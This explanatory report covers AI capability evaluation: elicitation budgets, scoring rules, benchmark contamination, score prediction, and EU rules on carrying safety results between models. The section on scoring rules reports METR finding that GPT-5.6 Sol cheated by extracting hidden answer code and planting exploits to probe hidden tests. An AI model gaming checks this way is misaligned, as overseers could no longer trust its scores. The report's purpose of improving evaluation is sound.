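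Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't provide strong evidence that a capability is absent. They allow one exception in principle for misuse, where evaluators only have to find more of a model's capabilities than any attacker would. Repeated failures to elicit a capability can then be useful evidence that attackers won't elicit it either, if the evaluators have tried hard enough. One way to try harder is to raise the computing budget until the success rate levels off.

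Another check is to have independent teams attempt the same tasks, since the second may find what the first missed, as happened with Project Naptime. The overlap between their results also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one team gets a model to complete 30 tasks and another gets it to complete 28, including 21 of the first team's 30. The second team found 70% of the first team's successes. If it also found 70% of all the tasks the model can complete with such methods, the total is 28/0.7 = 40, three more than the 37 the model completed across both teams. Teams that have read the same papers tend to miss the same things, so the true total is probably higher.

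Evaluators can also test a version without safety training, so that refusals don't look like inability, or train the model further on similar tasks. Failure after this further training is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after a few prompts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* against data leakage, which would occur here if test tasks got into the training examples. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can train a model on kinds of security flaw that humans have not yet discovered.

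Even a thorough search needs a safety margin, because people will find better prompts and tools after the test. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to test both at the level where a capability becomes dangerous and within a margin of it. A model that fails every task at the dangerous level may be far from it or just short of it, and easier tasks help show which.

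### An elicitation sweep

Suppose an evaluator has 100 hacking tasks and a company has set its risk threshold at solving 40% of them. The evaluator fixes the harness and tools, then gives each of two models five attempts at every task, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. For each success, the evaluator records how many tokens the model had used by then. An attempt that succeeds after 8 million tokens counts as a success at a budget of 10 million and a failure at 5 million, so a single set of runs gives the whole curve:

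S(t) = attempts that succeed within t tokens / all attempts

The results below are invented.

| Token budget per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| 5 million | 19.2% | 20.4% |
| 10 million | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| 25 million | 30.4% | 22.8% |
| 50 million | 35.2% | 23.0% |

An evaluator who stopped at 5 million tokens would have judged model B slightly better. The next step is to measure how steeply each curve is rising at the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, use

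g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where cap is the largest budget tested. The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as a plateau. Model A's value is 4.8/0.301, or about 16. Its 35.2% is only a lower bound, and if the trend continued, one more doubling of the budget would take it to the 40% threshold. The evaluator can't report that model A is below the threshold.

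Model B's value is 0.2/0.301, or about 0.7, so its curve has levelled off 17 points short, but this plateau applies only to this harness. The evaluator should read the failed attempts. If model B kept submitting the same wrong answer, more tokens would probably not help, but a new tool or procedure might. The evaluator would then have to rerun the whole sweep with that change.

The evaluator should also put an error bar on the slope. Between 25 and 50 million tokens, model B gained one success in 500 attempts. If it had gained two, its slope would have been 1.3, and the same rule would have classed the curve as still rising.

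### Curves from recent models

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported a pattern much like model A's. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models from November 2025 and earlier far larger token budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra budget. AISI cautions that it had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

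McFadyen and colleagues then compared subjects by running six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in one simple harness and adding earlier AISI data on hacking. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, measured from the usual budget to the largest one tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
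|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

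McFadyen and colleagues report little gain from raising budgets beyond the usual level on the two software benchmarks. For TerminalBench, this is mainly because the largest budget tested was less than 1.5 times the usual one. Its curve was almost as steep as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it varied widely between models and the subset had only 12 tasks. With ten attempts per task, one late success is enough to put a model above the cut-off for a plateau.

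HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, with all six models' scores levelling off within the usual token budget. But the plateau was specific to one way of using tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest budget among ten separate attempts and kept the best answer, the share of tasks with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, the same change added less than 3 points, and it lowered the score for three of the newer models.

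Scores for all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. Results were more mixed on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview both levelled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 was probably stuck at steps it couldn't do, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32 steps. McFadyen and colleagues used a newer version of Mythos Preview than AISI's first tests did, and the earlier version's scores were still rising at 100 million tokens.

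Small token budgets are particularly misleading for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, in both AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and hour-long tasks needed millions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and shortens the estimated time horizon.

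For the best models on hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Anyone who tested only at the smaller budget would have needed a sevenfold safety margin to allow for the budget alone. For models released over the previous year, the fitted rate of progress was also about 60% higher at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A trend measured at one budget may therefore not hold at another, even though METR's doubling time hardly changed when analysts varied the statistical assumptions behind it.

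AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking at what budget the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing. It is also looking for ways to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. Until such predictions have proved reliable, a score that is still rising at the largest budget tested supports only a lower bound on the model's capability.

### How scoring rules change the result

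A score is a sound lower bound on a model's capability only if the successes are real. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

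METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule affected the result more than sampling error in the standard estimate did.

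Each rule depends on a different assumption. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate Sol, which might have solved the task honestly if it had found no loophole. Scoring it as a success credits Sol with software work it didn't do, though finding the loophole is also a skill, and it matters to anyone worried about hacking. Leaving the attempts out assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as its other results predict. Even 11.3 hours could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

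METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, along with the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### What the transcripts add

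METR could compare scoring rules only because it had looked at what the model did as well as whether it passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that evaluators should do this routinely. The researchers read hundreds of agent transcripts and compared the problems they found with those reported by METR, AISI and others.

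A problem threatens internal validity if it breaks the link between the score and the model's capability, as copied web answers, faulty graders and missing tools do. It threatens external validity if it breaks the link between capability and real-world usefulness, as when an agent writes working code that no maintainer would accept. Harmful actions that a correct final answer conceals, such as breaking a company's rules along the way, belong to a separate safety category.

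A token limit can belong to either of the first two categories, depending on the claim. If the claim is about a model's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, a limit that stops the model early threatens internal validity. If the claim covers only that model in that harness with that token limit, the measurement is sound, and the limit matters only when someone applies the result to an attacker with more tokens.

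The researchers' detailed example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They used language models to help examine the transcripts of 13 agents, then checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

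Removing the faulty tasks, about half of the benchmark, raised the agents' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues take this to mean that the benchmark hid about half of the agents' capability. But the averages imply that agents reliably passed only 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so removing those tasks was almost bound to double the score. The higher score doesn't show that agents would have passed 40% of the faulty tasks if someone had repaired them. The researchers also began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which made them more likely to find unfairly hard tasks than overly easy ones. The evidence that 20.8% is too low is strong, but the 40.0% figure is less certain.

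GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed about the same share of tasks reliably, but the transcripts also showed that customers who pushed for an exception to the rules were about four times as likely to get one from GPT-4 Turbo. This difference, which did not appear in the scores, would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

### Matching the conditions to the claim

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes requirements for elicitation. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the capabilities of likely misusers and how the company expects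 people to use the model. In late 2025, the institute looked for such methods in the publications of eight developers. It found them for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Some of those five, including Meta, had not signed the Code.

The Code's two conditions can call for different tests. A score from maximal elicitation is relevant to judging risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and may be willing to pay for many failures. The expense is also modest, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But there is good reason not to advertise such a score to customers. As critics often point out, customers don't spend 50 million tokens on one problem, with a grader to tell the model when it is right.

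In the invented sweep, raising model B's budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens would use about 15 billion extra tokens for three more successes. A buyer would probably stop at 10 million. Irregular's measure of cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, would help find the best stopping point. A safety official would have reason to continue, because the larger budget shows that model B has levelled off and model A hasn't.

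Feedback is harder to justify than cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 points when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked. Someone who asks a hard scientific question often can't check the answer. They may also have to rely on the model's last answer, whereas the main analysis credited the best one. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

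Gekker and colleagues recommend choosing test conditions to suit the decision the result will inform. The evaluator asks who might cause harm, what they already know and which capability they lack. An employee who wants to sabotage a power company already knows its network, so testing how well the model gathers public information about the company would add little. A realistic test would also give the model internet access, since attackers have it. But the model may then look up a published flaw, in which case its success would not show that it can discover new ones. An evaluator who needs evidence about both realistic attacks and the discovery of new flaws has to run the test with and without internet access and report the results separately. Assumptions about the user's skill matter as much as assumptions about access, since a novice may get far less out of a model than a professional evaluator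 does.

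## Carrying a result from one model to another

Even under well-chosen test conditions, a result comes from one model, which its developer will probably replace within months. Someone judging the successor can apply the old result to it, run a few tests on it and predict its other scores from those, or rerun the old test and compare the two scores. Comparing the scores assumes that the test still measures the same ability in the new model.

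Applying the old result directly is the riskiest choice, especially when the old model failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Anyone who concluded from the first score that AI fails three-quarters of such tasks would have been badly wrong within a year, even allowing for the faults OpenAI later found in the test.

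### Predicting scores from other scores

A few scores from the new model are much more informative. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The resulting table has 11,172 cells, of which only 2,604 (23.3%) contain a score. They found that the table is close to rank 2, which means that two numbers for each model and two weights for each benchmark nearly reproduce it:

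score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The u values describe the model, the v values describe the benchmark, and the score is measured in standard deviations above that benchmark's average. For example, if an invented model has u = (1.5, 0.5) and a benchmark has v = (0.8, −0.4), the predicted score is (1.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) = 1, or one standard deviation above average. If the table has exactly rank 2, 434 u and v values are enough to fill all 11,172 cells.

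The first number works like general capability. Its weight has the same sign for all 133 benchmarks, so a model with a higher value should do better on all of them. The second number separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.4 are near opposite ends of its range.

The main evidence for rank 2 is that Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden scores best with two factors. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation between models in blocks of the table with no missing scores. This evidence is weaker because the blocks are small. The one with 13 benchmarks has only six models, which can differ in at most five independent ways.

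The BenchPress predictor converts percentage scores to log-odds, puts all benchmarks on a common scale and estimates an average level for each model and each benchmark. It then fits two factors to the variation those averages leave unexplained, so in practice it uses three numbers per model. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 percentage points. For pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark, the completed score table had them in the right order 92.1% of the time.

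A stricter test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, and predicted each model's scores using only models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score and 4.8 with five. With ten it was 2.6, but this understates the error because the calculation counts the known scores as perfect predictions. For a model with 30 published scores, ten of the 30 errors would be zero, so the median would be at roughly the 25th percentile of the 20 real errors.

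The error also varied about 40-fold between models. It was larger when few of a model's scores were known, when no model in the table had a similar pattern of scores, and when BenchPress could learn only from much older models. Removing the other models from the same company made no clear difference, so a similar pattern of scores seems to matter more than a shared maker. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second predictor to estimate which predictions to trust, and the fifth it rated most trustworthy had a median error of 1.8 points. An evaluator could skip some of the tests with trustworthy predictions and spend the money on tests with doubtful ones.

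All of this work predicts scores on one benchmark from scores on others. Benchmarks share features that real work lacks, such as clear instructions and a definite end. If models have memorized answers to several public tests, the table contains their inflated scores, and BenchPress will predict the next inflated score quite accurately. The table has no column for whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. To add one, someone would have to observe that outcome for enough models, and the same two factors might not predict it.

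### Model size and the abilities behind the scores

BenchPress works without a theory of why scores rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford, proposes one. It combines latent factor models, which psychologists use to infer a few hidden abilities from patterns in test scores, with scaling laws, which AI researchers use to predict performance from quantities such as a model's size.

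Kearns argues that factor models mistake size for ability. When he fitted an ordinary one to 19 sets of BIG-Bench Hard problems, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the scores had in common, and it correlated with the models' parameter counts. Scaling laws have a different weakness, since they make no allowance for measurement error. His structured capabilities model has two steps:

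abilities = w × log(size) + individual variation

transformed scores = L × abilities + measurement error

Here w describes how strongly size affects each ability, and L describes how much each problem set depends on each ability. Two models can therefore differ in ability despite being the same size, and get different scores despite having equal ability.

To test the model out of sample, Kearns left out one problem set at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted set to learn how that set related to the abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method that extracts abilities from scores without a term for measurement error, and 3.561 for predictions from size alone.

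The structured model outperformed its rival on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and one set, Temporal Sequences, contributed 70% of the gap between their averages. This is weak evidence that the structured model predicts better. There is stronger evidence against relying on size alone, which gave an average error about three times as large. All three methods also did worse on the top 20% of scores than on the scores they were trained on, and a new model that outperforms its predecessors will usually score in that top range.

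### When the same question is easier for one family

Rerunning an old test on a new model avoids having to predict its result, but comparing the scores requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way for every model compared. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. The paper discusses comparisons between machines and people, but the condition also applies to two families of models, since they are two populations.

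Item-response theory, which separates the ability of a test-taker from the difficulty of a question, gives the condition a precise form. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the regression Keller and colleagues recommend, with difficulty in place of easiness. Invariance holds if each question has the same difficulty for every model.

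Suppose a question has difficulty 1 and two models both have ability 0. Each has a 27% chance of answering correctly, since 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. Suppose also that the question and its answer were in the training data of one model's family. This contamination might lower the difficulty to −1 for that family alone. The model from that family would then have a 73% chance and the other would still have 27%, even though both still have ability 0.

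The effect is smaller over a whole test when only some of the questions leaked. If all the questions have difficulty 1 and a fifth of them leaked, the contaminated model scores 36% and the clean one 27%. An evaluator who assumed invariance would infer from the 36% score that the contaminated model has an ability of 0.43 instead of 0.

Psychometricians look for such questions by estimating difficulties separately for each group. Since P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, the two sets of estimates have no common zero point. Psychometricians set one using anchor items, which are questions that appear equally hard for both groups. They then measure how far the difficulty of every other question has shifted between the groups and flag shifts too large to be chance.

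In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this method to translations of the same questions. They gave 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages to 103 models. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors. They traced the instability in the rankings to particular questions rather than whole languages. Some mathematics problems kept almost the same rank in every language, while others moved across much of the range.

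Comparing families of models is harder because each family has to contain enough models. If every model has ability 0 and answers independently, the estimated shift in the example (from 1 to −1) has a standard error of about √(10.2/n) with n models per family. Detecting this shift on one suspect question four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 20 models per family. Searching for it across a suite of 500 questions, with a strict correction for chance findings, takes nearly 60. Detecting a shift half as large, from 1 to 0, takes about 70 models per family even for a single question.

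Few companies have made that many comparable models. The BenchPress table contains 20 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Anthropic, and they span several years. Related models also tend to make the same mistakes, so even more models are needed.

The method also fails if every question has leaked, because lowering all the difficulties by 2 has the same effect on the scores as raising the model's ability by 2. Evaluators then need either new questions written after the model's training ended or direct evidence that the model has memorized the old ones.

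### Changes that can break the link

Besides contamination, new training methods may also make an old test stop being comparable. Since late 2024, many companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer, but this doesn't seem to have changed how total scores on different benchmarks relate to each other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found reasoning models' scores easier to predict than those of other models, perhaps because the table had more reasoning models to learn from (51, against 31 non-reasoning models). However, their predictions for the newest third of models were worse when they trained on the oldest third than when they trained on the middle third. Their data are total scores, so they can't show whether individual questions kept the same relative difficulty.

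A new architecture is a bigger change. Zeng and Papailiopoulos name architecture as a factor that might affect prediction, but they did not test it. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) gives a conceptual reason for caution, though no measurements. Suppose a company claims that its new system learns from feedback while in use, and supports the claim with a benchmark of how many trials a system needs to master a task. A conventional model whose weights stay fixed during use might reach the same score through its earlier training. The two systems would then differ only in situations unlike the test. A buyer whose tasks closely resemble the test could ignore the distinction, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the system will do in unfamiliar conditions.

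In a multi-agent system, several copies of a model divide the work or check one another, and the group can score higher or lower than a single copy. If one copy solves a problem 30% of the time, ten independent copies with a perfect checker would solve it 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If five copies each had to complete one stage of a job and each succeeded 90% of the time, the whole job would succeed only 59% of the time. Both calculations assume that the copies are independent, which real copies are not. The closest measured result comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who found that making ten separate attempts helped much more on HealthBench than on FrontierMath. There was no communication between those attempts, and a grader picked the best one, so a system of cooperating agents needs its own test.

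Fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model's behaviour without changing its scores on familiar benchmarks. Rerunning the old benchmarks would not have revealed the extra errors in the warm-sounding models that Bengio and colleagues describe. After fine-tuning, evaluators have to test whatever the new training could plausibly have changed, including dangerous skills that the original model lacked.

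Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights less precisely. The BenchPress table can't show how much compression affects results, since it includes only one configuration of each model. An evaluator can measure the effect by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. If the compressed model failed 40 tasks out of 500 that the original solved, and solved 38 that the original failed, their scores would differ by only 0.4 percentage points, although the outcome changed on 78 tasks. Some of those changes would be ordinary variation between runs, so the evaluator should also run the original twice to see how many outcomes change without compression.

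Developers can also train a model on the type of task in a benchmark without using the benchmark's questions. This improves a real skill, but a narrower one than readers tend to infer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research suggesting that the second factor in benchmark scores partly reflects this training. On public coding tests, the effect of this training is hard to separate from the effect of memorized answers.

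### The end of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that software engineering was a key component of the company's "Medium" risk level for autonomy. A high score was meant to help show that a model had reached that level. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised others to do the same.

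OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the benchmark's tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were not in the issue, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested.

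That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no honest attempt could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. Some of the 82 are merely very hard, so the true ceiling is somewhat higher. The audit covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the version of Django that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they remembered. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. All three models that GPT-5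 questioned reproduced details of some original repairs or issue texts, occasionally word for word.

This probe doesn't require a large family of models, so it is more practical than searching for shifted difficulties. But it shows only that a model has seen a task, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this exposure added to any score.

The two faults, unreasonable tests and memorized repairs, reinforce each other. A task with an unreasonable test is nearly impossible for a model that has to work from the issue, but easy for one that remembers the repair. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect better memory, so the benchmark stopped being valid for the highest-scoring models first. Large differences between weaker models may still reflect skill, though Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

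OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After a review by AI agents, a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is probably higher in part because it also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient.

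If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests and lucky guesses would explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

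OpenAI had checked the replacement benchmark for the contamination that spoiled its predecessor, but had not yet audited the new tests as thoroughly as the old ones. Both audits came after leading scores had reached about 80%, so the public had no warning while the scores were losing their meaning. It would help to set a fixed rule for when to re-examine a benchmark, and to check whether maintainers accept the patches that pass its tests.

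### The EU's "similarly safe" rule

The EU's Code of Practice lets companies rely on one model's safety results for another in some cases. Companies that sign the Code must have qualified outside evaluators assess their most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the company has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. An encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that the first exception applies to a model "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the Code, and that the comparison rests partly on benchmark performance.

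*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the purpose with Anthropic's three sizes of model. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little extra to do for the smaller two. This is sensible because the smaller models are weaker and from the same generation, so repeating every expensive test on Haiku would probably reveal little about risk.

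The rule is harder to defend for models that merely have similar scores, because it assumes that the benchmarks cover the relevant dangers. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four dangers that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Benchmark scores are low rank, so models that match on several tests tend to match on others, which gives the rule some support. But a median error of 4.6 points could hide a large difference on the one test that matters. BenchPress also predicts badly for outliers, such as a model with special training in biology.

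The test conditions have to be comparable too. In the hypothetical sweep in the previous section, models A and B did about equally well with few tokens, but A did much better than B with more. If B were the approved model, testing both with few tokens would make A look similarly safe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) tells companies to consider computing power at the time of use when they assess risk, and a comparison at one small token budget would not do that.

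Measurement invariance matters as well, because contamination of the approved model's results can hide an increase in capability. If the approved model had seen a fifth of the questions in the earlier example, it would score 36% with an ability of 0. A new, uncontaminated model with an ability of 0.43 would also score 36%. The company would report equal scores even though the new model is more capable than the one regulators accepted.

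Small tests can hide large differences between models. If two models each solve 20 of 100 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. Finding no significant difference is therefore not enough to carry a result from one model to the other. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than the old one. They fix the largest acceptable difference in advance, then show that the true difference is smaller. A company could do the same for each dangerous skill by showing that the new model's advantage, including the margin of error, is below 5 points, for example. If both models score near 20%, this would take about 350 tasks for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and about twice as many for a good chance of success. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce the number needed.

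Outsiders may be unable to check which standard a company used. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are also exempt from the Code's requirement to publish summaries of safety reports.

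## Carrying a result from the test to a deployment setting

An evaluator may have tested the very model that a company is about to release and still not know how often it will succeed with customers. One reason is that customers bring a different mix of tasks. If the evaluator can sort tasks into types, a weighted average corrects for the mix:

deployment accuracy = sum over types of (share of deployment × accuracy on that type)

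Suppose 80% of the tasks in a test are routine, and the model solves 90% of them. The other 20% are hard, and it solves 40% of those. Its score is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 80%. In a deployment with 40% routine tasks and 60% hard ones, the same model would solve (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.4) = 60%.

Suppose a tenth of the deployment consists of a task type that the test left out, while the rest keeps the same 40:60 mix. The tested types contribute 0.9 × 60 = 54 points. The untested type could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the evaluator can state only a range of 54% to 64%. If the evaluator assumes that the new tasks are no easier than the routine ones and no harder than the hard ones, the range narrows to 58% to 63%.

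Reweighting also increases the sampling error. If the test had 100 tasks and only 20 were hard, the 60% estimate depends mostly on those 20, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 7 percentage points on the original score to about 13 on the reweighted one.

### When accuracy within a type changes

The calculation assumes that the model does as well on each type of task in deployment as it did in the test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark on which similar assumptions failed. The benchmark, PHMForge, has 99 scenarios about predicting faults in industrial equipment. When researchers replaced its precise queries with the vaguer ones that operators tend to write, the success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. The success rate also varied by type of equipment, from 84.1% for bearings to 42.7% for motors, even though the scenario format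 was the same.

An evaluator can account for the difference between bearings and motors by treating them as separate types. The effect of wording is harder to correct for, because the evaluator has to know how operators will write before any of them has used the system. If vague wording caused the same proportional loss on both types in the example above, deployment accuracy would be about 36% instead of 60%.

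Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe systems for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that performed differently from one hospital to another. There was evidence that the systems could exploit information specific to a hospital, and sorting the X-rays by type of patient would not have corrected for that. Mukundan and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot has a fixed mix of inputs to reweight, since what users type next depends on what the model has just told them. They recommend stating which relationships should stay the same in the new setting, and why.

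### Whether rankings carry over

Even someone who only has to choose between systems can't always rely on a test result, because the systems' ranking can change in a new setting, although it held for the ImageNet models. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition for AI agents that maintain industrial equipment. It compares teams' results on 11 public scenarios with their results on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar equipment. In the execution track, where teams wrote the code that carries out a plan, the rank correlation between the two was −0.13. One team fell from 73% to 45%, while two others rose from 45% to 64%. In the planning track the correlation was 0.69, although scores fell by 11 points on average.

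The correlation of −0.13 is weak evidence that rankings don't carry over. It comes from only 13 teams, which had just five distinct public scores. With 11 scenarios, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 15 points. Every team also had to use the same language model, so the true differences between teams were probably small. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.64 to +0.45 and treats the result as only suggestive. It also cites a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, so how well a ranking transfers seems to depend heavily on which two sets of tasks are compared.

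The paper proposes that leaderboards rank systems by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between ranks on the tested tasks and ranks on new ones. A correlation describes a whole leaderboard, however, so each system needs a number of its own:

PV = α × average score − β × spread of its ranks in new conditions − γ × spread of its scores across scenarios

The ranking favours systems that perform consistently as well as strongly. The three new conditions would be a random set of held-out tasks, a type of equipment left out of the ranking, and reworded queries. Patel and El Maghraoui's team set thresholds in advance for abandoning their position. For example, they would expect rank correlations below 0.85 in at least two of the three conditions, and one of the top three systems to drop out of the top five in at least 10% of trials.

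They have not run this experiment or fixed the weights α, β and γ. Even if the experiment succeeds, it will only compare benchmark tasks with each other. They have no data on whether the rankings predict outcomes in a working plant, such as how often operators override the system.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Suppose two agents both score 80%. One solves the same 80% of tasks on every attempt, and the other has an 80% chance of solving each task. Once a company knows which tasks the first agent fails, it can give those to a person. It can't do that with the second agent, which would solve ten tasks in a row only 11% of the time.

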